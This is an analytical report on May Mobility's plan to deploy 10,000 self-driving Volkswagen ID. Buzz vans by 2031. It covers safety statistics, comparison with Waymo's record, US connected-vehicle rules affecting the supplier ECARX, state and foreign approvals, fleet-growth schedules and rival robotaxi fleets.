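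It is unclear how many vans one person at May would cover. Suppose each van needs help once every two hours, for two minutes each time. One person covering 15 vans would then be busy for about 15 minutes an hour. But if a power cut turned off the traffic lights and all 15 vans needed help at once, the last would wait 28 minutes. Sharing requests among staff in several cities would shorten the wait, unless the same problem affected those cities too.

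May has announced a partnership with the Japanese trading company ITOCHU to expand remote support for a larger operation, beginning with BELLSYSTEM24, a customer service outsourcing company (May Mobility, 2025). Such a company knows how to recruit people and cover shifts around the clock, but its staff would need training to decide whether a van can safely cross a solid line to pass a lorry.

In Grand Rapids, where the vans carry people in wheelchairs, the operator's job also includes helping passengers, according to Help Me Connect. A remote worker can talk to a passenger but can't fasten a wheelchair to the floor.

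### What so few miles can prove

The mileage means little without a count of crashes. May gave none when it announced its totals in May 2026, and neither Nordqvist nor EconoTimes reported one with the later figures. The November articles by EconoTimes and Stumpf mention no crash, recall or investigation involving May, but both are about a new van, so the omission is very weak evidence of a clean record. Companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, so its crash and recall records are a much better place to look.

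Even a perfect record over this distance would prove little about the worst crashes. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is:

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting this probability to 5% gives λn ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n clean miles would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

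For 1.1 million miles without an event, the bound is about 2.7 events per million miles. That is more than 200 times the 2023 US road death rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles, which has fallen slightly since. Human drivers would average about 0.014 deaths over 1.1 million miles, so May would probably have had none even if its vehicles were ten times as dangerous as ordinary cars.

May's vans would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. How long that takes depends on the size of the fleet. The table is based on each van driving 50,000 miles a year, somewhat less than in the earlier cost example, to allow for repairs and days with few riders.

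| Vans in service | Miles a year | Time to drive 240 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 48 years |
| 1,000 | 50 million | Almost 5 years |
| 10,000 | 500 million | About 6 months |

May therefore can't prove this before it builds the fleet. It could do so within months of running the full fleet, but by then thousands of passengers would be riding in the vans every day. If the vans were exactly as safe as human drivers, a fleet of 10,000 would have about six deaths a year.

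### Waymo's much larger record

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the best evidence that driverless vehicles can be safe. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles, about 245 times May's total, and estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries.

The estimate depends on a human benchmark, the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the benchmark and 84% fewer involving cyclists, with the same reduction for motorcyclists. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it can't improve its results by blaming other drivers.

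Waymo's Atlanta results are especially relevant to May, which works there with Lyft. Over more than 5.4 million miles without a driver in the city, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. That distance is about five times what May has driven in two countries, with or without an operator.

Waymo's comparison is open to reasonable objections. The company chooses the benchmark and analyses its own crashes, although it publishes the data and method. Human drivers also fail to report many minor injuries to the police, so the benchmark has to include an estimate of the unreported crashes. If that estimate is too high, Waymo looks safer than it is.

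The choice of streets also matters, because a car that mostly drives slowly through city centres will have different crashes from one on country roads. Waymo (2023) argued that fair comparisons have to allow for road type, traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day. Another objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars without automatic braking, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

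None of these objections easily accounts for a reduction of more than 80%. If the true human rate in Atlanta were only half Waymo's estimate, Waymo's cars would still have had about 72% fewer injury crashes. There is much less evidence on deaths. At 270 million miles, Waymo has only just passed the distance at which a record with no deaths would show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. A single death, whoever caused it, would raise that distance to about 375 million miles.

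### Why Waymo's results do not carry over to May

Waymo's results show that a driverless fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not that May's will. May uses different software, sensors and vehicles, and its own staff decide when a service is ready to run without operators on board. The same caution applies when a fleet owner compares any two suppliers.

By contrast, NHTSA began investigating the self-driving system of another company, Avride, in May 2026 after finding 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some vehicles changed lanes into the path of other cars, while others failed to slow for stopped traffic or hit objects partly blocking the lane. One crash caused a minor injury. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could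 make them merge without yielding or leaving a safe distance. The company said its crash rate per mile had fallen steadily.

All 16 Avride crashes happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. A monitor doesn't prevent every crash, so a fleet partner could learn something even from May's supervised miles if May published the crashes that happened during them. That count would be a minimum, since the same software would probably have crashed more often without an operator.

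May's record is only a partial guide to how safe the new van will be. The company began rolling out its fifth-generation software in May 2026, and only about one in eight of its rides has taken place since then, so older software drove most of the 1.1 million miles in the record. The ID. Buzz will also brake differently from the Sienna and have its sensors in different places.

Engineers can replay scenes recorded by the Siennas through the new software to check whether it would still have avoided a crash. These replays are useful evidence, but they can't expose a fault that exists only in the new van, such as a blind spot beside its sliding door. Every large software update raises the same problem, because nobody can be certain that the miles driven before it are still evidence of how safely the vehicle drives.

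### How soon May could have better evidence

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so they allow an earlier comparison with human drivers. Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the human injury-crash rate. If the 841 prevented crashes cover all 270 million miles, its cars prevented about 3.1 per million miles. If the percentage reduction was the same everywhere as in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 3.6 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates.

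At that rate, human drivers would have had about four injury crashes over May's 1.1 million miles, and the chance of their having none would be only about 2%. It would therefore be encouraging if May had none, but a single injury crash would raise the upper bound on its rate to 4.3 per million miles, which no longer rules out the human rate. The result would also apply only to the software and operators together, on streets that were probably quieter than Waymo's.

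The driver-out miles alone can't support even this conclusion. The table's 400,000 miles is a rough upper limit based on May's ride counts, and the other two distances are illustrative.

| Driver-out miles with no injury crash | 95% upper bound, injury crashes per million miles | Compared with the estimated human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 7.5 | 2 times |
| 100,000 | 30 | 8 times |
| 20,000 | 150 | 42 times |

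A modest fleet of ID. Buzz vans could provide much better evidence. If the vans have half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, May would typically need about 3.3 million driver-out miles, with about six injury crashes, to show that they are safer. A hundred vans could drive that far in eight months. Miles with an operator on board would not count, so the road tests planned for early 2027 will probably contribute little at first. The first hundred production vans could provide the evidence within a year of starting to run without operators, provided that May publishes their crashes and its fleet partners wait for the results before buying thousands more.

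## The laws the fleet must satisfy

May Mobility would need several approvals to run 10,000 vans. In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built and which technology they may contain, while the states decide whether a vehicle may drive without a person at the wheel. Japan and European countries require their own approvals. The hardest law for May to satisfy is a US national security rule on Chinese and Russian vehicle technology, because May's engineering partner, ECARX, has close ties to the Chinese carmaker Geely.

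### What the connected vehicle rule bans

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in January 2025. The bureau's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that China and Russia can force companies to cooperate with their intelligence services, which might then collect data from American vehicles or control them remotely. Both dangers are greater for a robotaxi because it films the streets all day and receives instructions from remote staff.

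The department first considered regulating six vehicle systems, including driver assistance and battery management. After carmakers and suppliers objected, it kept two: the connectivity system, which is the hardware and software that let a vehicle communicate wirelessly, and the automated driving system, for which it restricted only the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* lists three bans.

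| Ban in the United States | Starts with |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling vehicles with driving or connectivity software from companies linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of connected vehicles by manufacturers linked to China or Russia, whoever supplied the parts | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware from companies linked to China or Russia | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year |

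The rule covers vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded, including the ID. Buzz, but exempts those already on the road. May's production vans are due from 2028, so the software ban would apply to all of them. The hardware ban would probably apply to most, since vans of the 2030 model year could arrive in 2029 and the plan runs to 2031.

The bans cover anything that a linked company "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied", according to eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online text of the rule, which was current in July 2026. The Next Web reported that ECARX would move production out of China, though ECARX's own announcement doesn't commit to this. Moving production would not be enough to avoid the bans, because ECARX would still have designed the parts.

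The Next Web also wrote that a Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026 had added restrictions. The Bureau's June 2026 authorisations cite the existing rule and the executive order behind it, not a new act, so the act may still have been a bill.

### Whether ECARX counts as linked to China

A company is linked to China if it is incorporated or headquartered there, or has its principal place of business there. It is also linked if a Chinese citizen, resident or company has the power to direct its important decisions. That power can come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority" of them, seats on the board or an informal arrangement, and it counts even if nobody uses it.

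ECARX's London headquarters settles only one of these points, because its principal place of business could still be in China. ECARX (2025) gave investors a Shanghai address as recently as March 2025, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that only 28% of its 2025 revenue came from overseas. Its chief executive, Ziyu Shen, wants to reduce China's share to about half by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Geely-Linked Car Electronics Maker Eager to Shed Chinese Roots* (2025). Even if he succeeds, much of the company's business will still be in China when the last of May's 10,000 vans are due.

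Ownership is the bigger problem. In June 2023, Geely's founder, Li Shufu, held 48.2% of the votes in ECARX, and Shen held another 30.3%. Those figures are old and assume that investors exercised all their rights to new shares. But The Next Web called Li the largest shareholder in May 2026, and Bloomberg described him as controlling the company six months earlier. A stake close to half, with no larger shareholder, fits the idea of a dominant minority very well.

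On the available evidence, ECARX very probably counts as linked to China, although the Commerce Department has not published a decision on it and Li may have reduced his voting power since 2023. May Mobility could not plausibly claim ignorance, because under the rule a company acts "knowingly" if it is aware of a high probability that a supplier has such a link.

### Which of ECARX's parts the rule could catch

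ECARX expected in May 2026 to supply the central computer and all the sensors. The consequences differ from part to part.

| Part, if ECARX supplies it | Could the ban apply? | Starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Driving computer, without its software | Only if it also handles wireless communication | Model year 2030 |
| Software on that computer | Yes, if it directly enables driving or connectivity | Model year 2027 |
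| Cameras, lidar and radar | No, if they do nothing but sense | None |
| Motion sensors | No | None |
| Connectivity unit | Yes | Model year 2030 |
| Connectivity software | Yes | Model year 2027 |

The department allows the computer as driving hardware because it restricts only the software of driving systems. But central computers often do several jobs, and if this one also processed data from the mobile network, its chips could count as connectivity hardware. May Mobility could avoid this by putting the modem in a separate unit from another supplier and keeping communication functions off ECARX's computer.

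Software is the most urgent problem. May writes the program that determines what the van does, but that program needs an operating system and middleware, which passes data between the sensors, the program and the controls. If ECARX wrote either one and that software directly enabled the driving system, the ban would apply from the first production van. Firmware, the code that directly runs a single device such as a camera, is exempt. So is open-source software, unless a company has modified it for its own use without sharing the changes.

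Software components that existed before 17 March 2026 are also exempt, as long as no linked company maintains or changes them after that date. This exemption is of limited use to May because it announced its agreement with ECARX two months after the cut-off, and any custom software written since then would be too new. ECARX could offer older code, but somebody else would have to maintain it, because the code would lose its exemption if ECARX issued a security patch.

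The sensors are the easiest part. The rule doesn't cover equipment that only handles automotive sensing, and motion sensors don't need a radio. That exclusion doesn't extend to software on the central computer that turns lidar data into a list of nearby cars and pedestrians, because that software is part of the driving system. ECARX might therefore be able to sell May a lidar but not the program that interprets its data.

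The van needs a connectivity unit so that remote staff can help it, but ECARX did not list one among the parts it would supply. May could use Volkswagen's unit or buy one from a supplier with no link to China. If May uses Volkswagen's, it still has to check who made the unit and its software.

ECARX's role appeared narrower in November, which would reduce the problem but not necessarily remove it. Engineers usually write some software to connect a driving kit to a van. If the van couldn't drive itself without that software, the ban could apply to it.

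May's own software should carry much less legal risk. May has foreign shareholders, including Toyota, but the rule does not require a declaration just because foreigners own shares in an American company, as long as they don't control it.

### Who sells the finished van

Under the rule, a US company that fits a driving system to vans for sale counts as a manufacturer, even if Volkswagen built everything else. At least 60 days before the first sale of each model year, that company must certify that the driving and connectivity software has no banned link. It must also be able to produce records of who wrote the software.

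In the United States, it would be safer for May to import the vans and install the kit itself than for ECARX to deliver them ready to run, which was the original idea. If ECARX counted as linked to China, the ban on linked manufacturers would stop a US subsidiary of ECARX from selling the finished vans, even if every part came from an American supplier. The ban would also stop the subsidiary from running a commercial robotaxi service.

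The road tests planned for early 2027 can probably go ahead before anyone settles these questions. The software ban applies to importing or selling a vehicle, and May would do neither if it bought 2025 vans already in the country, fitted the kit and tested them itself. Starting the tests on time would therefore not show that the department had accepted ECARX's technology.

### How the partners could get permission

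A company can ask for a "specific authorisation" to do something the rule would otherwise ban. The importer or manufacturer applies, so the applicant would probably be May. The application has to name the real owners of the companies involved, explain what the Chinese-linked technology does, and show how the applicant would keep the Chinese government from accessing or influencing it. For example, May might let an independent laboratory check every software update and give ECARX no remote access to the vans.

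The Bureau aims to decide within 90 days but can take longer. An authorisation normally lasts at least one model year, so May might have to renew it several times before 2031. The Bureau can also withdraw it at any time. Because the rule exempts vehicles already on the road, losing an authorisation would stop new deliveries without necessarily taking existing vans out of service. If the Bureau refused an authorisation, May would have 45 days to appeal within the department.

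In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026) added another route. A supplier can apply to put itself and its products on an Approved Supplier Registry, and manufacturers can use registered products without a specific authorisation. This suits ECARX well, since it could apply on its own behalf and sell an approved computer to several American customers. But the Bureau can require safeguards before listing a supplier and can remove one at its discretion. The registry was not yet running in June, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*, a law firm's summary, described only its "potential" to make approvals easier.

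The other change that month revised the limited-use exceptions, which ArentFox Schiff called narrow. A small first batch of vans would not be exempt either. The Bureau dropped a planned exception for small businesses importing fewer than 1,000 units a model year and told them to seek specific authorisations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Two General Authorizations and More FAQs*.

ECARX said in May 2026 that successful deployment was "subject to regulatory determination". It did not name the regulator, and the phrase could also cover approvals to drive on public roads. EconoTimes repeated the caveat in November. Neither EconoTimes nor Monika reported that May or ECARX had applied for an authorisation, received one or explained how they would comply.

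May can request an advisory opinion on whether the rule bans a particular transaction, and the Bureau has given itself 60 days to reply. May has good reason to ask early, because an unfavourable answer in early 2027 would leave time to replace ECARX's software or computer, whereas the same answer after validation would mean repeating much of the engineering and testing.

### Polestar's refusal and Volvo's approval

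The closest comparison is Polestar, a Swedish electric car brand that also belongs to Li's group. In June 2026, the department refused to authorise Polestar's US sales, even though the company builds the Polestar 3 in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). Polestar confirmed the refusal to investors in September, and DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026) described the company as facing a major restructuring of its American business.

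Polestar's case shows that neither a European headquarters nor an American factory guarantees approval. But a connection to Li does not rule it out, since Volvo, another Swedish carmaker in Li's group, got permission to keep selling cars in the United States. In *U.S. Bans Polestar From Selling Cars*, King (2026) considered the two companies to be in exactly the same position.

Polestar needed permission to sell its own cars, while May is an American company that could keep control of the vans and their data and use ECARX only as a supplier. That difference helps ECARX's case, but ECARX might supply software close to the steering and brakes, where the department most fears remote control. The Bureau does not publish its decisions on specific authorisations, so outsiders can't tell why it treated Volvo differently from Polestar or how much May's ownership would help.

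American companies face the same process. Ford has asked for permission to keep selling the Lincoln Nautilus, which has software installed in China, according to *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026).

The rule applies only in the United States. May could use a different computer or software there and ECARX's full system in Europe and Japan, but having to develop and test two versions would make it harder to halve the cost of each van.

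### Federal safety standards

American law also sets safety standards for the vehicle itself, including its brakes, lights, airbags and roof strength. The manufacturer certifies that each model complies and does not need government approval before selling it. NHTSA, the road safety agency, can test the vehicle later and order a recall. The standards do not include a driving test for software.

Keeping the steering wheel and pedals makes compliance much easier. Volkswagen has already certified the American ID. Buzz with these controls, and no federal standard requires a person to sit in the driver's seat. May should therefore need no exemption if the finished van still meets every standard. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has had to seek exemptions because its vehicle has no manual controls. If May removed the controls, it would need four years to get exemptions for 10,000 vans, even using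 its full quota each year, because NHTSA can normally exempt only 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

Installing the driving kit could make May an "alterer", a company that makes more than minor changes to a certified vehicle before its first sale to a user. An alterer must add a label with its name and certify that the altered vehicle still complies. If May installed the kit after a fleet partner had bought the van, it would still be illegal for May to knowingly disable required safety equipment.

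Several parts of the kit could affect compliance. A sensor in the side of the van might obstruct a curtain airbag, and a connection to the high-voltage battery could increase the risk of electric shock after a crash. Equipment that controls the brakes must not interfere with the required stability control. May Mobility or ECARX would need test results or engineering analysis for each change, which would be much easier to produce with Volkswagen's data.

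The alterer is also responsible for defects in what it adds. If the driving software had a safety defect, May would have to report it to NHTSA and offer a free repair, much as Avride did when it recalled its software in August 2026. A wireless update could fix thousands of vans quickly, though they might have to stay parked until the update was ready.

### Crash reports and pending federal law

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, with or without a safety operator. Under the June 2025 version of the agency's order, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

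If a van scraped a parked car and caused $1,500 of damage, May would include the crash in its next monthly report. May would have to report the crash within five days if the van knocked over a cyclist at the same speed.

These reports are public, although companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details. They do not include the miles each fleet has driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

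Congress has tried for years to pass a national law on self-driving vehicles. In early 2026 the House was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and require developers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that their system is safe. The higher limit would help Zoox more than May, because May's vans can keep their controls. Requiring a safety case could help May's partners, who now have little to rely on besides May's assurances.

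### State permission to run without an operator

States decide who may drive on their roads, and their requirements vary widely.

| State | Permission for driver-out service | What it means for May |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | State authorisation under a 2025 law | The company certifies that its vehicles meet the requirements and gives emergency services a plan for dealing with them |
| Georgia | No separate driver-out permit; a 2017 law sets the conditions | The vehicle must be registered and insured, obey traffic law and be able to reach a safe stop |
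| Michigan | Allowed by state law since 2016 | The automated system can legally count as the driver |
| Minnesota | No comparable law when May began there in 2022 | May has worked with the state transport department, but its legal position is less settled |
| California | Separate permits for driverless vehicles and for carrying passengers | Approval comes in stages, with much more reporting |

Texas tightened its rules with a 2025 law that added the authorisation and lets the state's motor vehicle department suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public. Texas also stops cities from regulating self-driving vehicles, so Arlington could not ban May's vans even if residents objected.

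May can enter Georgia and Michigan legally with little difficulty, and it has already driven without operators in both states. Its legal position in Minnesota is less certain. The reported driverless services in Grand Rapids and Eden Prairie suggest that the state has been willing to accept them, but a few vehicles in publicly backed services are a weak precedent for hundreds of taxis in Minneapolis.

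California takes much longer. A company needs permits from the motor vehicle department to test with an operator, to test without one and to deploy. It needs further permits from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers. Waymo received its driverless testing permit in October 2018 but could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. If May started in 2027 and took as long, it would miss its 2031 target there, though a later applicant might move faster than Waymo, which went first.

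California can also suspend permits quickly. In October 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department concluded that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. May could build its American fleet without California, but it would give up some of the country's largest ride-hailing markets.

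Airports usually control who may pick up passengers at their terminals, so a fleet with state permission to operate throughout a city could still be barred from airport pickups, which are among its most valuable trips.

### Japan and Germany

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, but an operator needs a permit from the public safety commission of each prefecture where it runs them. The commission consults the local mayor and checks the operator's plan, including who will supervise the vehicles and respond to a crash. The transport ministry separately approves the driving system and the conditions in which it may be used. Carrying passengers for money usually also requires a taxi or bus licence, so May would need a licensed partner.

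Volkswagen already sells a right-hand-drive ID. Buzz in Japan, so May would not have to convert the van from left-hand drive. May has carried passengers there in other vehicles, but the ministry would have to assess its self-driving system in the new van. Permission is local, so approval for a service in Nagoya would not allow May to open one in Tokyo.

Germany passed a law for Level 4 vehicles in 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and then a state authority approves the area where it will operate. The operator must also appoint a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or shut down the driving system. May's remote assistance staff could fill that role, but they would need the required training. A passenger service also needs a transport licence.

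German approval does not automatically allow May to run the same service in France or Spain. The European Union created a common approval for automated driving systems in 2022, but initially limited it to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Under that limit, May could add at most 6,000 vans from 2028 through 2031, and each country would still decide where the vans could carry passengers.

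## The path to 10,000 vans and the competing fleets

May Mobility aims to deliver its first production vans in 2028. If its deadline is the end of 2031, it has at most four years to deliver 10,000, an average of at least 2,500 a year. Few fleets start that fast, so most of the vans would probably arrive near the deadline.

### What the target requires

May has not published a yearly schedule, so this one is illustrative.

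| Year | Vans delivered | Average per week | Total at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| 2029 | 1,000 | 19 | 1,200 |
| 2030 | 3,000 | 58 | 4,200 |
| 2031 | 5,800 | 112 | 10,000 |

More than half of the vans arrive in the last year, which makes the total very sensitive to delay. If the first deliveries slipped to 2029 and the later ones slipped by as much, the fleet would have only 4,200 vans at the end of 2031. Without any delay, the total would also be 4,200 if "by 2031" means the start of that year.

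Whether May means 10,000 vans in service or 10,000 delivered in total matters less, because even if each van drove 50,000 miles a year and lasted only three years, or 150,000 miles, only the first 200 would have worn out by the end of 2031.

On this schedule, the fleet has to grow 50-fold in the three years after 2028. The yearly growth factor g is:

$$g = \left(\frac{10{,}000}{200}\right)^{1/3} \approx 3.7$$

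The fleet would have to grow to 3.7 times its size each year for three years. Starting with 1,000 vans in 2028 instead of 200 would lower that factor to about 2.2, but fleet partners would then have to order most of those vans before May had finished testing.

Fitting the driving kits looks manageable. In 2031, May and its partners would have to finish about 22 vans every working day. If each van took 40 hours of skilled work (an invented figure), the job would need about 130 full-time workers. That is the workforce of a small factory, though far larger than that of a workshop converting a few Siennas at a time.

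Depots could take longer. In the earlier cost example, a van drives 180 miles a day and uses about 85 kilowatt-hours. A depot charging 250 of these vans over eight hours at night needs about 2.6 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 2,000 American homes. The full fleet would need 40 of these depots. An electricity company can take a year or more to connect a site that large, so partners would have to commit to sites for 2030 well before then, perhaps before seeing the vans run without operators in their own city.

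### May's present fleet

Stumpf noted that May has not said how many vehicles it operates. When KSL and Nordqvist covered the planned merger in September 2026, they reported numbers of rides and miles but not vehicles.

May's ride totals allow a rough estimate of how many vehicles it was using. It had given more than 525,000 rides by 20 May 2026 and more than 600,000 by 12 November, or about 3,000 a week in between. Waymo's cars each gave about 130 paid rides a week in early 2026. At that rate, May would have needed 23 vehicles. It probably used more, because most of its services are in quieter places and run shorter hours. At a quarter of Waymo's rate, it would have needed about 92.

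May therefore probably has 25 to 100 vehicles carrying passengers, plus some for testing. The two Minnesota services, which had five vehicles each when last counted, are consistent with that estimate. Growing to 10,000 would multiply the passenger fleet by at least 100.

Ridership would have to grow even more. At Waymo's rate of 130 weekly rides per vehicle, 10,000 vans would give 1.3 million rides a week, more than 400 times what May gives now. May can't reach that by opening more services like the one in Grand Rapids, Minnesota. It needs big cities, where it will compete with other robotaxis as well as human drivers.

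### Volkswagen's capacity to build the vans

Volkswagen could easily build enough vans. It delivered 60,700 ID. Buzz vans worldwide in 2025, according to Automobile Magazine's *VWN Deliveries 2025* (2026), a repost of a Volkswagen release. It delivered 30,000 in 2024, including 1,300 for the North American launch, according to Fleet.ie's *Deliveries of Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles in 2024 at same level*. Even the 5,800 vans in the last year of the illustrative schedule are less than 10% of the 2025 total. Deliveries can differ from production, but not by enough to matter here.

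Volkswagen also has spare capacity at its Hanover plant. Dobler (2026), in *VW-Werk Hannover*, wrote that production of the Transporter van had moved to Turkey and that the ID. Buzz does not fill the factory. An order for thousands of vans would be welcome there, and Stumpf saw the robotaxi plan as a way to keep the model in production.

The risk is that Volkswagen changes the model or the factory while May's partners are taking most of their vans. On the illustrative schedule, the partners take 8,800 of the 10,000 vans in 2030 and 2031. Volkswagen is already developing the van's successor, and Dobler also asked what would become of the plant from 2030. A partner could buy vans early and store them, but they would earn nothing in storage and their batteries would age.

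### May's promised and actual launch dates

May's record on launch dates is mixed, and its best result is in Atlanta. In November 2024, May and Lyft said they would start service there in 2025, and they did so that September, with safety operators on board. In a September 2026 report, Nordqvist describes the two Minnesota services as driver-out but says of Atlanta only that May works with Lyft there, so the operators were probably still on board a year after launch.

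In May 2025, Uber expected the first of May Mobility's vehicles to start in Arlington, Texas, by the end of that year, with more American cities to follow in 2026. By September 2026, May's investor presentation listed the Arlington launch for the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027.

The new date for Arlington is much more likely to mark the start of a first service than the removal of safety operators from an existing one. Nordqvist, who reported the date, calls the service "planned" and doesn't list Arlington among May's three current American locations. He doesn't say whether the service will run without safety operators, but Uber said it would begin with them. If that is still the plan, driverless rides in Arlington will start after the new date.

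| Promise | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft rides in Atlanta | 2025 | Began in September 2025 with operators |
| Driver-out Lyft rides in Atlanta | After launch, no date | None reported by November 2026 |
| Uber rides in Arlington | End of 2025 | Now planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Uber rides in other American cities | 2026 | None reported by November 2026 |
| Service with Grab in South-East Asia | 2026, if regulators allowed it | No rides from the region in May's November total |
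| Thousands of vehicles on Uber | "Next few years" from May 2025 | Not yet due |

The entry for Grab rests on indirect evidence. According to EconoTimes, May Mobility said in November that its rides came from the United States and Japan. But a small trial without paying passengers could have begun in Singapore or elsewhere.

The Arlington delay is surprising because May already knew the city, having run a public service there since 2021 with the transit company Via and the University of Texas at Arlington. Texas has also been one of the easier states for self-driving companies, and the Uber service uses Siennas, which May has run for years. May has not explained the delay. It may have been waiting for its fifth-generation software, which arrived in May 2026, and that would be a sensible reason. It may also have been saving cash. Either way, the company took at least a year longer than planned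 to launch a small service with a familiar vehicle, and the ID. Buzz is new to it.

### Volkswagen's own robotaxis

Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has been running shared rides in Hamburg with human drivers since 2019, so it already has depots, an app and regular passengers there. It is now adding the self-driving ID. Buzz AD. Popa reported that rides in the self-driving vans were still free and supervised in July 2026.

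EconoTimes reported that MOIA is due to test more than 100 vans in Los Angeles, with operators on board, before its planned launch there with Uber in late 2026. That test fleet would probably be larger than May's whole passenger fleet. MOIA also plans to supply up to 5,000 vans to Beep, a Florida company that runs self-driving shuttles for towns and transit agencies.

That number is a ceiling, like the 10,000 vans in the Uber deal, and series production has yet to begin.

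The two programmes are unlikely to compete for ordinary vans. If Uber, Beep and May's partners all took their full numbers, they would need 25,000 vans over several years, equal to about 41% of the ID. Buzz vans that Volkswagen delivered in 2025 alone. But if May needs the AD version's backup steering and brakes, it will need the same specialised vehicle as MOIA in the first years of its production, and Volkswagen would probably supply its own subsidiary first. Volkswagen may also find other uses for that vehicle. In September 2026 it showed a concept for a delivery version with parcel lockers in place of seats, according to Walsroder Zeitung.

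Competition for cities is more likely. May has not named the cities for its ID. Buzz fleet, so no overlap in Los Angeles is confirmed. Beep sells to the same kinds of customers that gave May most of its early business. It could offer them a van from the carmaker, with one company responsible for both the vehicle and its backup systems. May would then have to compete on price or on how well its software drives.

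Uber has no fixed number of places for robotaxis, so MOIA doesn't shut May out by joining first. But if both companies had vans in one city, they would compete for the same passengers. Uber could send each trip to whichever van was nearer or cheaper, and it could use the competition to push down what it pays both companies. Passengers would have little reason to prefer one company's ID. Buzz to the other's.

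Uber has other suppliers. Waymo's cars are on Uber's app in Atlanta and Austin, and Avride's are in Dallas, close to Arlington. In July 2025, Uber also agreed to put at least 20,000 Lucid electric cars with driving software from the start-up Nuro on its app over six years. Uber or its fleet partners will own those cars. The agreement is good evidence that somebody will pay for large numbers of robotaxis, but the money is going to one of May's competitors.

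### The other fleets

May's competitors have far larger fleets. Many of the counts below are about a year old, and most of these fleets have probably grown since.

| Company | Robotaxis | Rides per week | Published target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,067 (December 2025) | More than 400,000 paid (February 2026) | 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026 |
| Pony.ai | More than 1,700 (May 2026) | – | More than 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 |
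| Apollo Go (Baidu) | More than 1,000 (2025) | 250,000 without an operator (October 2025) | – |
| WeRide | About 1,000 (January 2026) | – | Tens of thousands of vehicles by 2030 |
| Tesla | Well over 500, many with a human driver (January 2026) | – | 1,500 vehicles by the end of 2025 |
| Zoox | About 50 (late 2025) | – | Factory capacity of 10,000 vehicles a year |
| May Mobility | 25 to 100 (estimate, November 2026) | About 3,000, some with operators (estimate) | 10,000 vans by 2031 |

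Waymo's figure comes from a December 2025 recall. The 2026 recall of 3,791 self-driving vehicles over flooded roads was almost certainly Waymo's too, because no other American company had that many. Recall counts can leave out vehicles with different software, so Waymo's fleet may be larger.

Tesla and Zoox could both have built more vehicles than they were ready to run without a person on board, which suggests that production is seldom the main obstacle. Tesla makes more than a million cars a year, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected about 500 robotaxis in Austin and 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he put the combined total at well over 500, and those in the Bay Area still had drivers. Zoox has a factory designed for 10,000 vehicles a year but had only about 50 on the road.

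The Chinese companies have grown fastest recently. Pony.ai's fleet grew 4.3-fold in 2025, from about 270 robotaxis to about 1,160. By May 2026 it had more than 1,700, according to Quartr's *Pony AI (PONY) Corporate presentation summary* (2026). That pace is slower, equivalent to about 2.5-fold growth over a full year. Weekly paid orders more than doubled between January and May, so its cars were also taking more orders on average.

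Pony.ai has also reached Europe before May Mobility. Quartr's summary lists a first commercial robotaxi service in Croatia and a presence in nine countries. May has European plans with CaoCao but has not announced a service there.

### How Waymo grew from hundreds to thousands

Waymo is the best American comparison because its growth is well documented and most of its cars run without operators. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Its fleet took almost four years to reach about 700 cars, in August 2024, then grew to 1,500 by May 2025 and 2,500 by November 2025.

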